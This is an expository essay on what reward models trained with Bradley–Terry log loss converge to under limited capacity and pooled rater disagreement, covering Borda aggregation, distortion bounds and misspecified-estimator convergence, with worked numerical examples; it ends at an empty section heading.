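# What reward models of limited capacity converge to

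## Reward models, their training loss and limits on what they can represent

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a few responses, the developers fit a reward model that predicts those comparisons, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. The reward model scores responses in place of the raters, who could not judge every response the policy produces during training.

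Errors in the reward model can pass into the policy, so it matters which function the fitting procedure arrives at. With little data, that function depends partly on chance, but with unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the lowest loss, it depends only on the loss, the source of the comparisons and the set of functions the model can represent.

### Collecting comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one. The best-known early pipeline built on such comparisons is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair becomes one comparison. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are better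 thought of as win probabilities than as facts about which response is better.

More recent datasets are cleaned more heavily. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They kept the three annotations that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They published pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie but left them out of the reward model's training set. Such choices affect the result before fitting begins, because they remove the most divisive pairs from the training data.

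Some comparisons don't come from raters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses pairs of Reddit stories and counts the story with more votes as the preferred one. Developers also use language models to label comparisons.

### From reward differences to a loss

To fit scores to comparisons one needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that response A beats response B with probability

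P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward function and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Predictions depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

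Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is σ(1) = 0.731. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss on this pair is therefore −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the rater chose A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the rater chose B. A model that scores A and B equally has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 in either case. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. This procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

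The population loss is the average training loss with unlimited data from the same source. If 70% of raters prefer A, a reward difference of 1 has a population loss of 0.7 × 0.313 + 0.3 × 1.313 = 0.613. The best possible difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, which predicts exactly 70% and brings the loss to 0.611. No scores can achieve a lower loss, because the raters disagree. A difference of 2 predicts 88% and has a loss of 0.727. This is higher than the 0.693 of equal scores, even though a difference of 2 ranks the majority's favourite first, because the log loss penalizes overconfident probabilities even when the ranking is correct.

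The part of the loss above the floor has a name. The KL divergence is the extra log loss paid for predicting one probability distribution when another is true. For a pair that A wins with true probability p and predicted probability q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.002 when the scores differ by 1, 0.082 when they are equal and 0.116 when they differ by 2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry population loss always equals a constant that no reward model can affect, plus the KL divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

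### What a model class leaves out

A model class is the set of reward functions that a given architecture, feature set and parameter bound can represent. A target reward function is realisable if it belongs to this class. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and no amount of data will make it match the target exactly. Much of the theory of preference learning assumes realisability, but Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this assumption often fails in practice.

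The limit is easiest to see in a linear head on frozen features. Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and adding a linear map from the last internal state to a single number. If they train only that map, every available reward is a weighted sum of features that earlier training fixed. Two responses with identical features must get identical scores, whatever the raters think of them. Changing one weight also changes the scores of all the responses that share the feature. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this linear case as a convenient simplification, because many developers train the features along with the head. *CRISP* (2026), for instance, reports reward models with a linear head on a fully trainable network.

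Training the whole network lets a reward model represent more functions, but still not all of them. Nobody can write down exactly which functions a network with 600 million parameters can represent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models in use range from roughly 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and that larger ones usually generalise better.

A bound on the weights restricts the class further. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) confines them to a compact set, which for a finite list of weights means a closed and bounded set. Bounds matter most for pairs on which raters are unanimous, because the log loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, and without a bound there may be no finite best score. The scores themselves can also be bounded. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no difference can exceed 2, so the Bradley–Terry model can never predict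 a win probability above about 88%. A penalty on large weights also discourages extreme functions, though it does so by changing what training minimises and leaves the class unchanged.

Even an infinitely large reward model cannot represent some preferences if it gives each response a single scalar score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a minimal case with three responses, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. This is a Condorcet cycle, a set of majority preferences that run in a circle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds requires a reward difference of ln 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to sum to 3 ln 2. But the differences between any three numbers, taken around a cycle, sum to zero. If all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest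 when the three responses have equal scores, which leaves an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison.

A policy can also serve as a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from its starting probabilities, so limits on the policy also limit the reward.

The standard historical example of a reward model with limited capacity in a real system is InstructGPT, which had a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of up to 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the small model saved a great deal of computation and that training a reward model at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still described reward models as usually much smaller than the language model.

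That is no longer a safe generalisation. In 2025 and 2026 the ratio runs in both directions:

- Scalar reward models of modest size remain common. The open *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series stops at 8 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues built theirs on a model of 70 billion.
- Some experiments match the two sizes, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does.
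- NVIDIA reversed the old proportion. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge of 235 billion parameters training a policy that, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), has 30 billion. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge built on the same 235-billion-parameter model.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether and has the policy grade responses itself.

Some evidence suggests that the extra capacity helps. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy of 4 billion parameters against judges of up to 14 billion, and judges larger than the policy still brought gains, at least among those that gave a verdict without written reasoning. They measured these gains with another learned model rather than with human raters.

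The large judges in these pipelines are mostly generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict. Many of them compare two responses, so the score one response receives can depend on the other. Such a judge is not a reward model in the strict sense, and its verdicts can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no scalar score can represent. The analysis of scalar scores applies to it only after its verdicts are reduced to one number per response. *Nemotron 3 Nano* does this by averaging over two comparisons.

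### Four functions that are easy to confuse

People speak loosely of "the reward" that a model learns or approximates. At least four functions might be meant.

The target reward is the reward function that would express the human judgement one wants to capture, and nobody can inspect it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call it the ground truth reward and treat the fitted model as a proxy for it. The unconstrained optimum is the reward function that minimises the population loss over all reward functions. The restricted optimum is the member of the model class with the lowest population loss, and a reward model approaches it as data accumulate. The projection is the member of the model class closest to a given function under a stated distance. Changing either the function or the distance can change the projection, so both need stating.

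In a toy case, three responses answer a medical question. A has one paragraph and contains a factual error. B has two paragraphs and corrects the error. C has three paragraphs and also corrects the error, but the rest is padding. A careful judge would rate B and C equally, and both well above A. The raters are in a hurry and overlook the error, so they split evenly between A and B, but 98% prefer C to either of the others because of its length. The three pairs are equally common in the data. The reward model's only feature is the number of paragraphs, and training can only adjust that feature's weight.

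| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reward | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Restricted optimum | 0 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Projection of the unconstrained optimum, by squared distance between reward differences | 0 | 2 | 4 |

(Each row starts at zero because only differences count.) The target reward and the unconstrained optimum differ because the raters made mistakes. The unconstrained optimum falls outside the model class, since a weight on paragraphs forces the reward to change by the same amount from A to B as from B to C. The last two rows are both inside the class, and either could be called the best approximation to what the raters expressed. A weight of 2 is closer in squared distance, with a total of 8 against roughly 10.8. A weight of 1.32 has the lower log loss, with an average KL divergence of 0.133 against 0.169. Shrinking C's lead over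 A from 4 to 2.64 only lowers the predicted probability from 98% to 93%, while the smaller weight better fits the pair on which the raters were evenly split. Log loss training therefore converges to 1.32, even though 2 is closer in squared distance.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the restricted optimum is a projection when distance is measured by KL divergence between win probabilities. Their result leaves open how much this optimum can differ from the projections people usually have in mind. Closeness to the raters also does not guarantee closeness to the target. In the toy case, both restricted functions put C clearly above B, which the careful judge would not. They also put B above A, which the careful judge would and the raters did not, but only because the corrected answer happened to be longer. A richer model class would reproduce the raters' mistake instead of correcting it by accident.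 For any fitted reward model, we therefore need to know when its restricted optimum agrees with the projection and when either of them is a fair account of human judgement.

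## What the loss asks for when any reward can be represented

Suppose for now that a reward model can give any score to any response. Training then converges to the unconstrained optimum, and any difference between that optimum and the target reward must come from the loss or the comparisons.

### When the raters agree

Take one pair, in which A wins with probability p. If the reward model scores A above B by d, the population loss is

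L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, which is negative when the model underestimates A's probability of winning and positive when it overestimates it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where the predicted probability equals the true one. The reward difference at that point is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that A wins.

One set of scores can fit all three pairs among responses A, B and C to a prompt only if the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. This is true if the Bradley–Terry model holds, since each of these log-odds is then a difference in the target reward. The target reward therefore minimises the loss on every pair at once. If the comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt, any other function that does so differs from the target reward only by a constant for each prompt. These constants don't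 matter, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe this as the case of a single annotator, whose reward function the fit recovers.

Ratings lead somewhere simpler. If raters give a response numbers u with mean ū, and the model gives it the score r, the average squared error is

average of (r − u)² = (r − ū)² + variance of u.

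Only the first term depends on r, so the best score is the mean rating, even when raters disagree. But the mean is meaningful only if one rater's 7 is equivalent to another's. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that an experimenter can check a stated ranking by offering the person the choice, but has no comparable test for how strong a preference is. Raters can also exaggerate to sway the result.

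### When they differ

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

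Suppose a quarter of the raters favour response A by 10 units of reward, and the other three quarters favour B by 1. Every rater chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Someone in the minority picks A almost every time, since σ(10) = 0.99995, while someone in the majority picks A with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. Over the whole pool, A's share of wins is

0.25 × 0.99995 + 0.75 × 0.269 = 0.452.

The log loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is ln(0.452/0.548) = −0.19, so the fitted reward is 0.19 higher for B. Mean utility, the average of what a response is worth to each rater, is higher for A by 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. Fitting honest ratings with squared error would have recovered this difference of 1.75.

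The sigmoid causes the reversal, because a rater who already picks A every time cannot pick it more often by caring more. If the minority favoured A by 100 units, A's lead in mean utility would grow to 24.25, but the fitted reward would still put B ahead by 0.19. The majority alone gives B 0.75 × 0.731 = 54.8% of all comparisons, so A cannot come out ahead however strongly the minority prefers it. The majority's near-indifference affects the data only by making their choices noisy, which helps A. If every rater always picked the option they preferred, A would win only 25% of comparisons and B's lead would be ln 3 = 1.10.

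Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic version. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed it.

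*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works out how much each rater counts, assuming that utilities are linear in some features and that feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. Nearly indifferent raters count the most because their choices are the least predictable. As a rater's preferences strengthen, their falling weight in the average offsets their growing utilities, so their pull on the fit levels off at a constant, as it did above between 10 and 100 units. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they add that the fit ignores the most decided raters in the limit.

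A different loss cannot fully repair this. If everyone in a pool favours B by 0.19, B has the higher mean utility, but the pool produces the same comparisons as the 25/75 pool. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons must give the same answer for both pools, so it is wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no such method can always recover even the order of mean utilities. Procaccia and colleagues show that with just two raters and two responses, the error in the mean reward can be arbitrarily large.

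Extra assumptions make it possible to recover the ranking by mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches it if raters' departures from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, except for some unusual distributions. Aouad and colleagues assume instead that departures are symmetric about the mean, so that the majority on each pair prefers the response with higher mean utility. Their estimator drops the log loss and maximises the number of comparisons that the reward ranks correctly. On simulated personas calibrated to real people, it disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, against 12% for the standard method. The 25/75 pool fails the symmetry condition badly, because a few raters are far to one side of the mean and many are slightly to the other.

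### The Borda count

With three or more responses and a mixed pool, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C usually do not sum to the log-odds of A over C, so the unconstrained optimum is a compromise between pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its ranking follows the Borda count, which orders responses by their average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any function, and comparisons drawn uniformly from all pairs. It also allows a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a finite optimum even when some response always wins or always loses.

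The proof needs one derivative. At the optimum, the loss must not change when the score of any single response y moves slightly. Without the penalty, this gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where z runs over the responses to the prompt. The fitted scores thus reproduce every response's average win rate, though not its win rate against any particular opponent. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry themselves, long before anyone applied it to language models.

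An example from Maskin shows how far the compromise can depart from a direct vote. In it, 45% of voters rank x above z above y, and 55% rank y above x above z. A majority prefers y to x, but x has the higher Borda count because every voter ranks x above z, while 45% rank z above y. Solving the equation above for these voters gives scores of about 1.52 for x, 0.99 for y and 0 for z. The fitted reward therefore predicts that x beats y 63% of the time, although only 45% of voters prefer x to y.

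The majority preferences in that example at least form a consistent order (y, then x, then z), but those in a Condorcet cycle do not, so no scalar scores can fit them exactly. A cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank A above B above C, another third B above C above A, and the rest C above A above B, pooling their preferences gives the win rates of the cycle that Dong and colleagues describe. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that even with three raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one as the number of responses grows. That cycle need not involve the best responses.

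Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that shows when Borda count and mean utility rank responses differently. If no rater chooses at random, a response's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ordering, whereas mean utility averages the utilities themselves. Percentiles compress the extremes, which hurt the students who needed the grant. The researchers acknowledge that this compression can also protect a population from a few people with extreme preferences.

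### Replacing the score with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement among raters and does not vanish with more data.

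They first tested the idea on an artificial problem in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is a for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is 2a or zero with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable, so mean utility is still a. However, the Borda count falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and an ordinary reward model's scores dropped there too. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread above 0.8.

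Their larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and a reward model trained on both halves does not receive as input which instruction applied. The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

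| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

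The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. All of the improvement comes from that step, since without it both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. Scoring by a low percentile marks down any response with a wide spread, whether raters disagree about harm or about taste. The researchers compared only scores and did not train a policy on them.

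The method was better at detecting the problem. According to the mean-and-spread model, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for the two together. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that a dataset mixes different standards. The method does not recover mean utility, because the impossibility result applies to distributional models too.

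### Is Borda a defensible way to combine raters?

Departing from mean utility is a fault only if mean utility was the goal. The Borda count is a respectable voting rule with a long history, and Maskin gives a new argument for it. Arrow's impossibility theorem requires society's ranking of x and y to depend only on how individuals rank x against y. Maskin considers this too strict because it rules out any sensitivity to how strongly people feel. A person's preference between x and y is probably stronger if they rank z between the two than if they rank z above or below both. Maskin therefore lets society's ranking also depend on how many options each person puts between x and y. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this weaker requirement along with several others that almost every voting rule meets. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's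 independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite numbers of voters.

The argument applies only partly to reward models. With two responses, no others can rank between them and Borda reduces to majority vote, so the argument does not justify the result in the 25/75 case. With more responses, inferring the strength of a preference from how many responses fall between x and y assumes that nothing distinguishes the responses in advance. But developers sample responses from a language model, so that number depends partly on what the model tends to write, including how many near-copies it produces.

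Borda rewards what Halpern and colleagues describe as breadth of acceptability. It favours a response that no group strongly objects to, and can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this partly explains why chatbots can feel like "the safe average". That reading of the mathematics is plausible, but other parts of training could produce the same blandness. Borda also doesn't always pick the compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three queries in which one strategy comes second every time and has the highest total utility, but Borda selects a rival that comes first twice and last once.

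Another line of work measures the damage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. In the 25/75 case, if each rater's less preferred response is worth nothing to them, A provides an average of 2.5 and B provides 0.75, so choosing B costs a factor of 3.3. Let β be the largest reward difference that any rater can have. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below

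(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if each rater makes a single comparison and there are many responses. The Borda count never does worse than the square of this number. For β = 1 the two limits are 1.08 and 1.17, so Borda costs little when preferences are mild. For β = 10 they are 5 and 25. Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons against any alternative and uses no scalar reward, achieves the lower limit.

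Those figures assume that the policy can move freely away from its starting probabilities. When it must stay close to them, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the loss from RLHF grows exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such losses require an extreme mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the policy produced before RLHF. They find that when the two match, RLHF produces a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This is reassuring for ordinary pipelines, but the lower limit still applies to every method, so strong minority preferences are not guaranteed to be safe.

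Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF on different grounds. They observe that developers often collect one label per pair, which makes every observed win rate 0 or 1. A response's Borda count is then the number of opponents it has beaten, so a response that beats all the others comes first. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting has the same effect and turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This makes the reward follow majorities, but with a single label the majority is one person, who in the 25/75 case would choose A 45% of the time. With a true majority vote, B would win every comparison, and the fit would lose the only evidence that the majority is nearly indifferent.

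A more promising remedy is to make the hidden context an input. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and can answer each group differently. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. In the 25/75 case, giving each group its preferred response would raise average utility to 3.25, compared with 2.5 from A alone. A reward model that took group membership as an input could also fit both groups exactly, since each group on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model.

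Even with unlimited capacity, the reward that minimizes the loss can still differ from human judgement. A larger reward model trained on the same anonymous comparisons would only reproduce B's lead of 0.19 more precisely.

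## Finding the restricted optimum and comparing it with the closest representable reward

Limited capacity shrinks the set of reward functions that training can choose from but leaves the loss function the same. Whether the restricted optimum is also the representable reward closest to the target depends on what the loss measures when no representable reward can reach the unrestricted minimum.

### What the excess loss measures

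If A beats B with probability p and the reward model predicts q, the average log loss on the pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its minimum, at q = p, is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of the raters' choice, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. Subtracting the entropy from the loss leaves the KL divergence KL(p‖q). Averaging over all the comparisons gives the identity that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

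population loss = average entropy + average KL(p‖q).

The entropy is the same for every reward model, so lowering the loss lowers the average KL divergence by the same amount. The restricted optimum is therefore the member of the model class whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the raters' in average KL divergence. Hjort (1990) derives this for logistic regression in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*. He calls the result the "least false" parameter value, because a wrong model has no true parameter value. A Bradley–Terry reward with linear features is a logistic regression on feature differences, so his derivation applies to it too. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove the same for rewards implicit in a policy.

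For a reward equal to a weight w times a feature, the optimum satisfies a simple equation. Let x be the difference in the feature between the two responses. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

average of x p = average of x σ(wx),

and a model with several features has one such equation for each. A model of unlimited capacity reproduces every response's average win rate, but a linear model reproduces only as many averages as it has features. In the medical example, where the only feature was the number of paragraphs, the fit matched a single number: how often the longer response won, with the pair that differed by two paragraphs counting double.

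Raters who disagree complicate the picture less than one might expect. If no scalar reward fits their preferences, the average KL divergence stays above zero even with unlimited capacity, and it is natural to ask whether a restricted model still approximates the unconstrained optimum. It does, exactly. The log loss on a pair with fitted reward difference m is

ln(1 + e^m) − pm,

so the raters' probabilities affect the loss only through the average of pm. When all pairs are equally common, that average depends on the raters only through each response's average win rate, which the unconstrained optimum reproduces. One could therefore replace the raters' probabilities with the unconstrained optimum's predictions, and every reward function would keep the same loss. A restricted model trained on the votes in Maskin's example therefore converges to the same function as one trained on a single noisy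 rater whose rewards are that example's unconstrained optimum.

A low excess loss also limits the error in the predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, by which KL(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)². If the average excess loss is 0.02, the root-mean-square error in the win probabilities cannot exceed 0.10. A low excess loss does not guarantee accurate rewards, however. If the target reward for A is 6 higher than for B and the model's is 12 higher, the excess loss on that pair is only 0.012, because A almost always wins under either difference.

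### Convergence when the model is wrong

These identities concern the population loss, but training minimises the loss on a sample. For any fixed parameter values, the sample loss converges to the population loss by the law of large numbers. That alone does not prove that the minimum of the sample loss approaches that of the population loss, because the two losses must be close at all parameter values at once.

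The statistician Peter Huber gave very general conditions for convergence in 1967. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, brought the theory into a single framework and emphasised its interpretation in terms of KL divergence. White's version of the theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one source.
- The parameters lie in a compact set, and the predicted probabilities vary continuously with them.
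- A single function with a finite average bounds the size of the log loss for every parameter value.
- One parameter value has a lower population loss than all the others.

The fitted parameters then converge to that value as data accumulate, whether or not the model is correct. White adds that the limit may not equal the quantity the researcher wants to know.

Most of these assumptions are mild for reward models. Comparisons taken from the same ranking may not be independent, but the whole ranking can be treated as one observation. The statistician Shalizi notes in a review that a later monograph by White also covers more or less dependent data. Bounded scores guarantee a finite average loss. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the log loss on any comparison is at most 2.13.

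Uniqueness is harder to establish. The parameters that minimize a neural network's loss are never unique, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the rewards. This lack of uniqueness matters only if two parameter settings with the same lowest loss produce different rewards.

If the model class is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards in the class is also in it, then all rewards in the class with the lowest loss give the same reward differences on the pairs in the data. Suppose two of them gave different values for some pair's reward difference. The log loss curves strictly upwards as a function of the reward difference, so the average of the two rewards would have a lower loss than either, which is a contradiction. A linear head on frozen features gives a convex class because averaging two weighted sums of the same features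 produces another.

When raters are unanimous, there may be no finite optimum. Telgarsky, Dudík and Schapire (2015) prove in *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* that in a linear class, every sequence of functions whose loss approaches the infimum has predicted probabilities that converge to the same model, even if the weights diverge. If the number of features is finite, minimising the loss on a growing sample is enough to reach that model in the limit.

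Their result applies only to inputs that occur in the data. They illustrate this with two clusters of points that many lines can separate. Two training runs could approach different lines that both classify the clusters perfectly but classify some points in the empty space between them differently. Two reward models could likewise match on every kind of response that raters compared but differ on a kind the raters never saw.

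The class of rewards that a network trained end to end can represent is usually not convex, because reproducing the average of two networks' outputs can take a larger network. The restricted optimum may then not be unique. Suppose the target rewards of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 2, every pair is equally common, and the model can raise either B or C above the other two responses, but not both. One optimum gives B a score of 0.80 and the rest zero, and the other does the same for C. Each has a loss of 0.644. Their average, which gives 0.40 to both B and C, would have a loss of 0.605, but it lies outside the class.

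Which of the two optima fits the sample better depends on whether B or C happened to win more comparisons, and this can keep changing as data accumulate, so the reward function need not converge even though the loss does. At any point the model ranks one of them clearly above the other, although the raters are indifferent between them.

Berk (1966) found similar behaviour in Bayesian inference when the model is wrong. The posterior can concentrate on several parameter values and may never settle into a limiting distribution over them. Exact ties are unusual, but *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) cites results showing that, for squared error and similar losses, learning can be slow even when the data source is only close to one with several optima. Gradient descent on a network may also stop short of the lowest loss, but this is a failure of the optimiser and would occur even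 if the optimum were unique.

### Least squares and the p(1 − p) weights

"The closest representable reward" often means the closest in squared distance, as in ordinary regression. The optimum under squared loss is exactly this reward. Suppose raters state how much better one response is than the other, and their statements average to the target difference d. As with ratings of single responses, the variance of the statements only adds a constant to the loss. If the model's difference is m, training therefore minimises the average of (d − m)², and the minimiser is by definition the least-squares projection. This holds for any model class and any size of misfit.

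Log loss works from wins and losses instead. Fix the target difference d, so that p = σ(d), and let the fitted difference m vary. The loss is lowest at m = d, and its curvature there is the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). For a small misfit, then,

KL(p‖σ(m)) ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(m − d)².

Close to the target, minimising the log loss amounts to a least-squares fit in which each pair has weight p(1 − p).

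| Target reward difference | Win probability | Weight p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |

A small error in a reward difference of 6 counts about a hundredth as much as the same error between evenly matched responses. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (2011) includes the same factor in the information matrix of logistic regression, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. If response A wins almost every time, one more win is very weak evidence about whether its lead is 5 or 7.

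The approximation is good only near the target. The slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of e when the reward difference changes by 1, so if the fitted difference is within 1 of the target, the true KL divergence is between 0.74 and 1.44 times the approximate value. Further away, overestimates and underestimates of the same size can have very different KL divergences. For a target difference of 6, predicting 12 gives a KL divergence of 0.012 and predicting 0 gives 0.676, about 55 times as much. Both predictions have a squared error of 36, so the approximation gives 0.044 for each.

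For a single pair, this asymmetry can be an advantage. Gopalan and colleagues restate the standard result that the best policy under a KL penalty makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a reward difference of 6 gives the better one a probability of 99.75%. Exaggerating the difference to 12 only raises that to nearly 100%, but missing it entirely, with a difference of 0, leaves the probability at 50%. The asymmetry becomes a problem when a limited model has to fit several pairs with the same weight, because the distance then determines which pairs it fits poorly.

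Log loss is one of many strictly proper losses, meaning losses whose average is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reviews the general identity that the average of such a loss equals an entropy term plus a divergence specific to that loss. All strictly proper losses lead to the true probabilities if the model class contains them, but otherwise each loss leads to its own projection. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses different losses to define a range of best approximations. Hjort makes the same point about estimation methods, which can all recover the truth when the model is right and still converge to different values when it is wrong.

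In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) recommend choosing the loss to suit its purpose. They expect this to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models that can fit the probabilities anyway. They also describe log loss as relying heavily on extreme probabilities. This is consistent with the table above, because they measure errors in probability and the table measures them in reward. Log loss weights a squared error in probability by 1/(p(1 − p)), which is large near 0 and 1. But a small change in reward changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Squaring that factor and multiplying by 1/(p(1 − p)) gives a weight of p(1 − p) on squared errors in reward.

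### A worked example with opposite rankings

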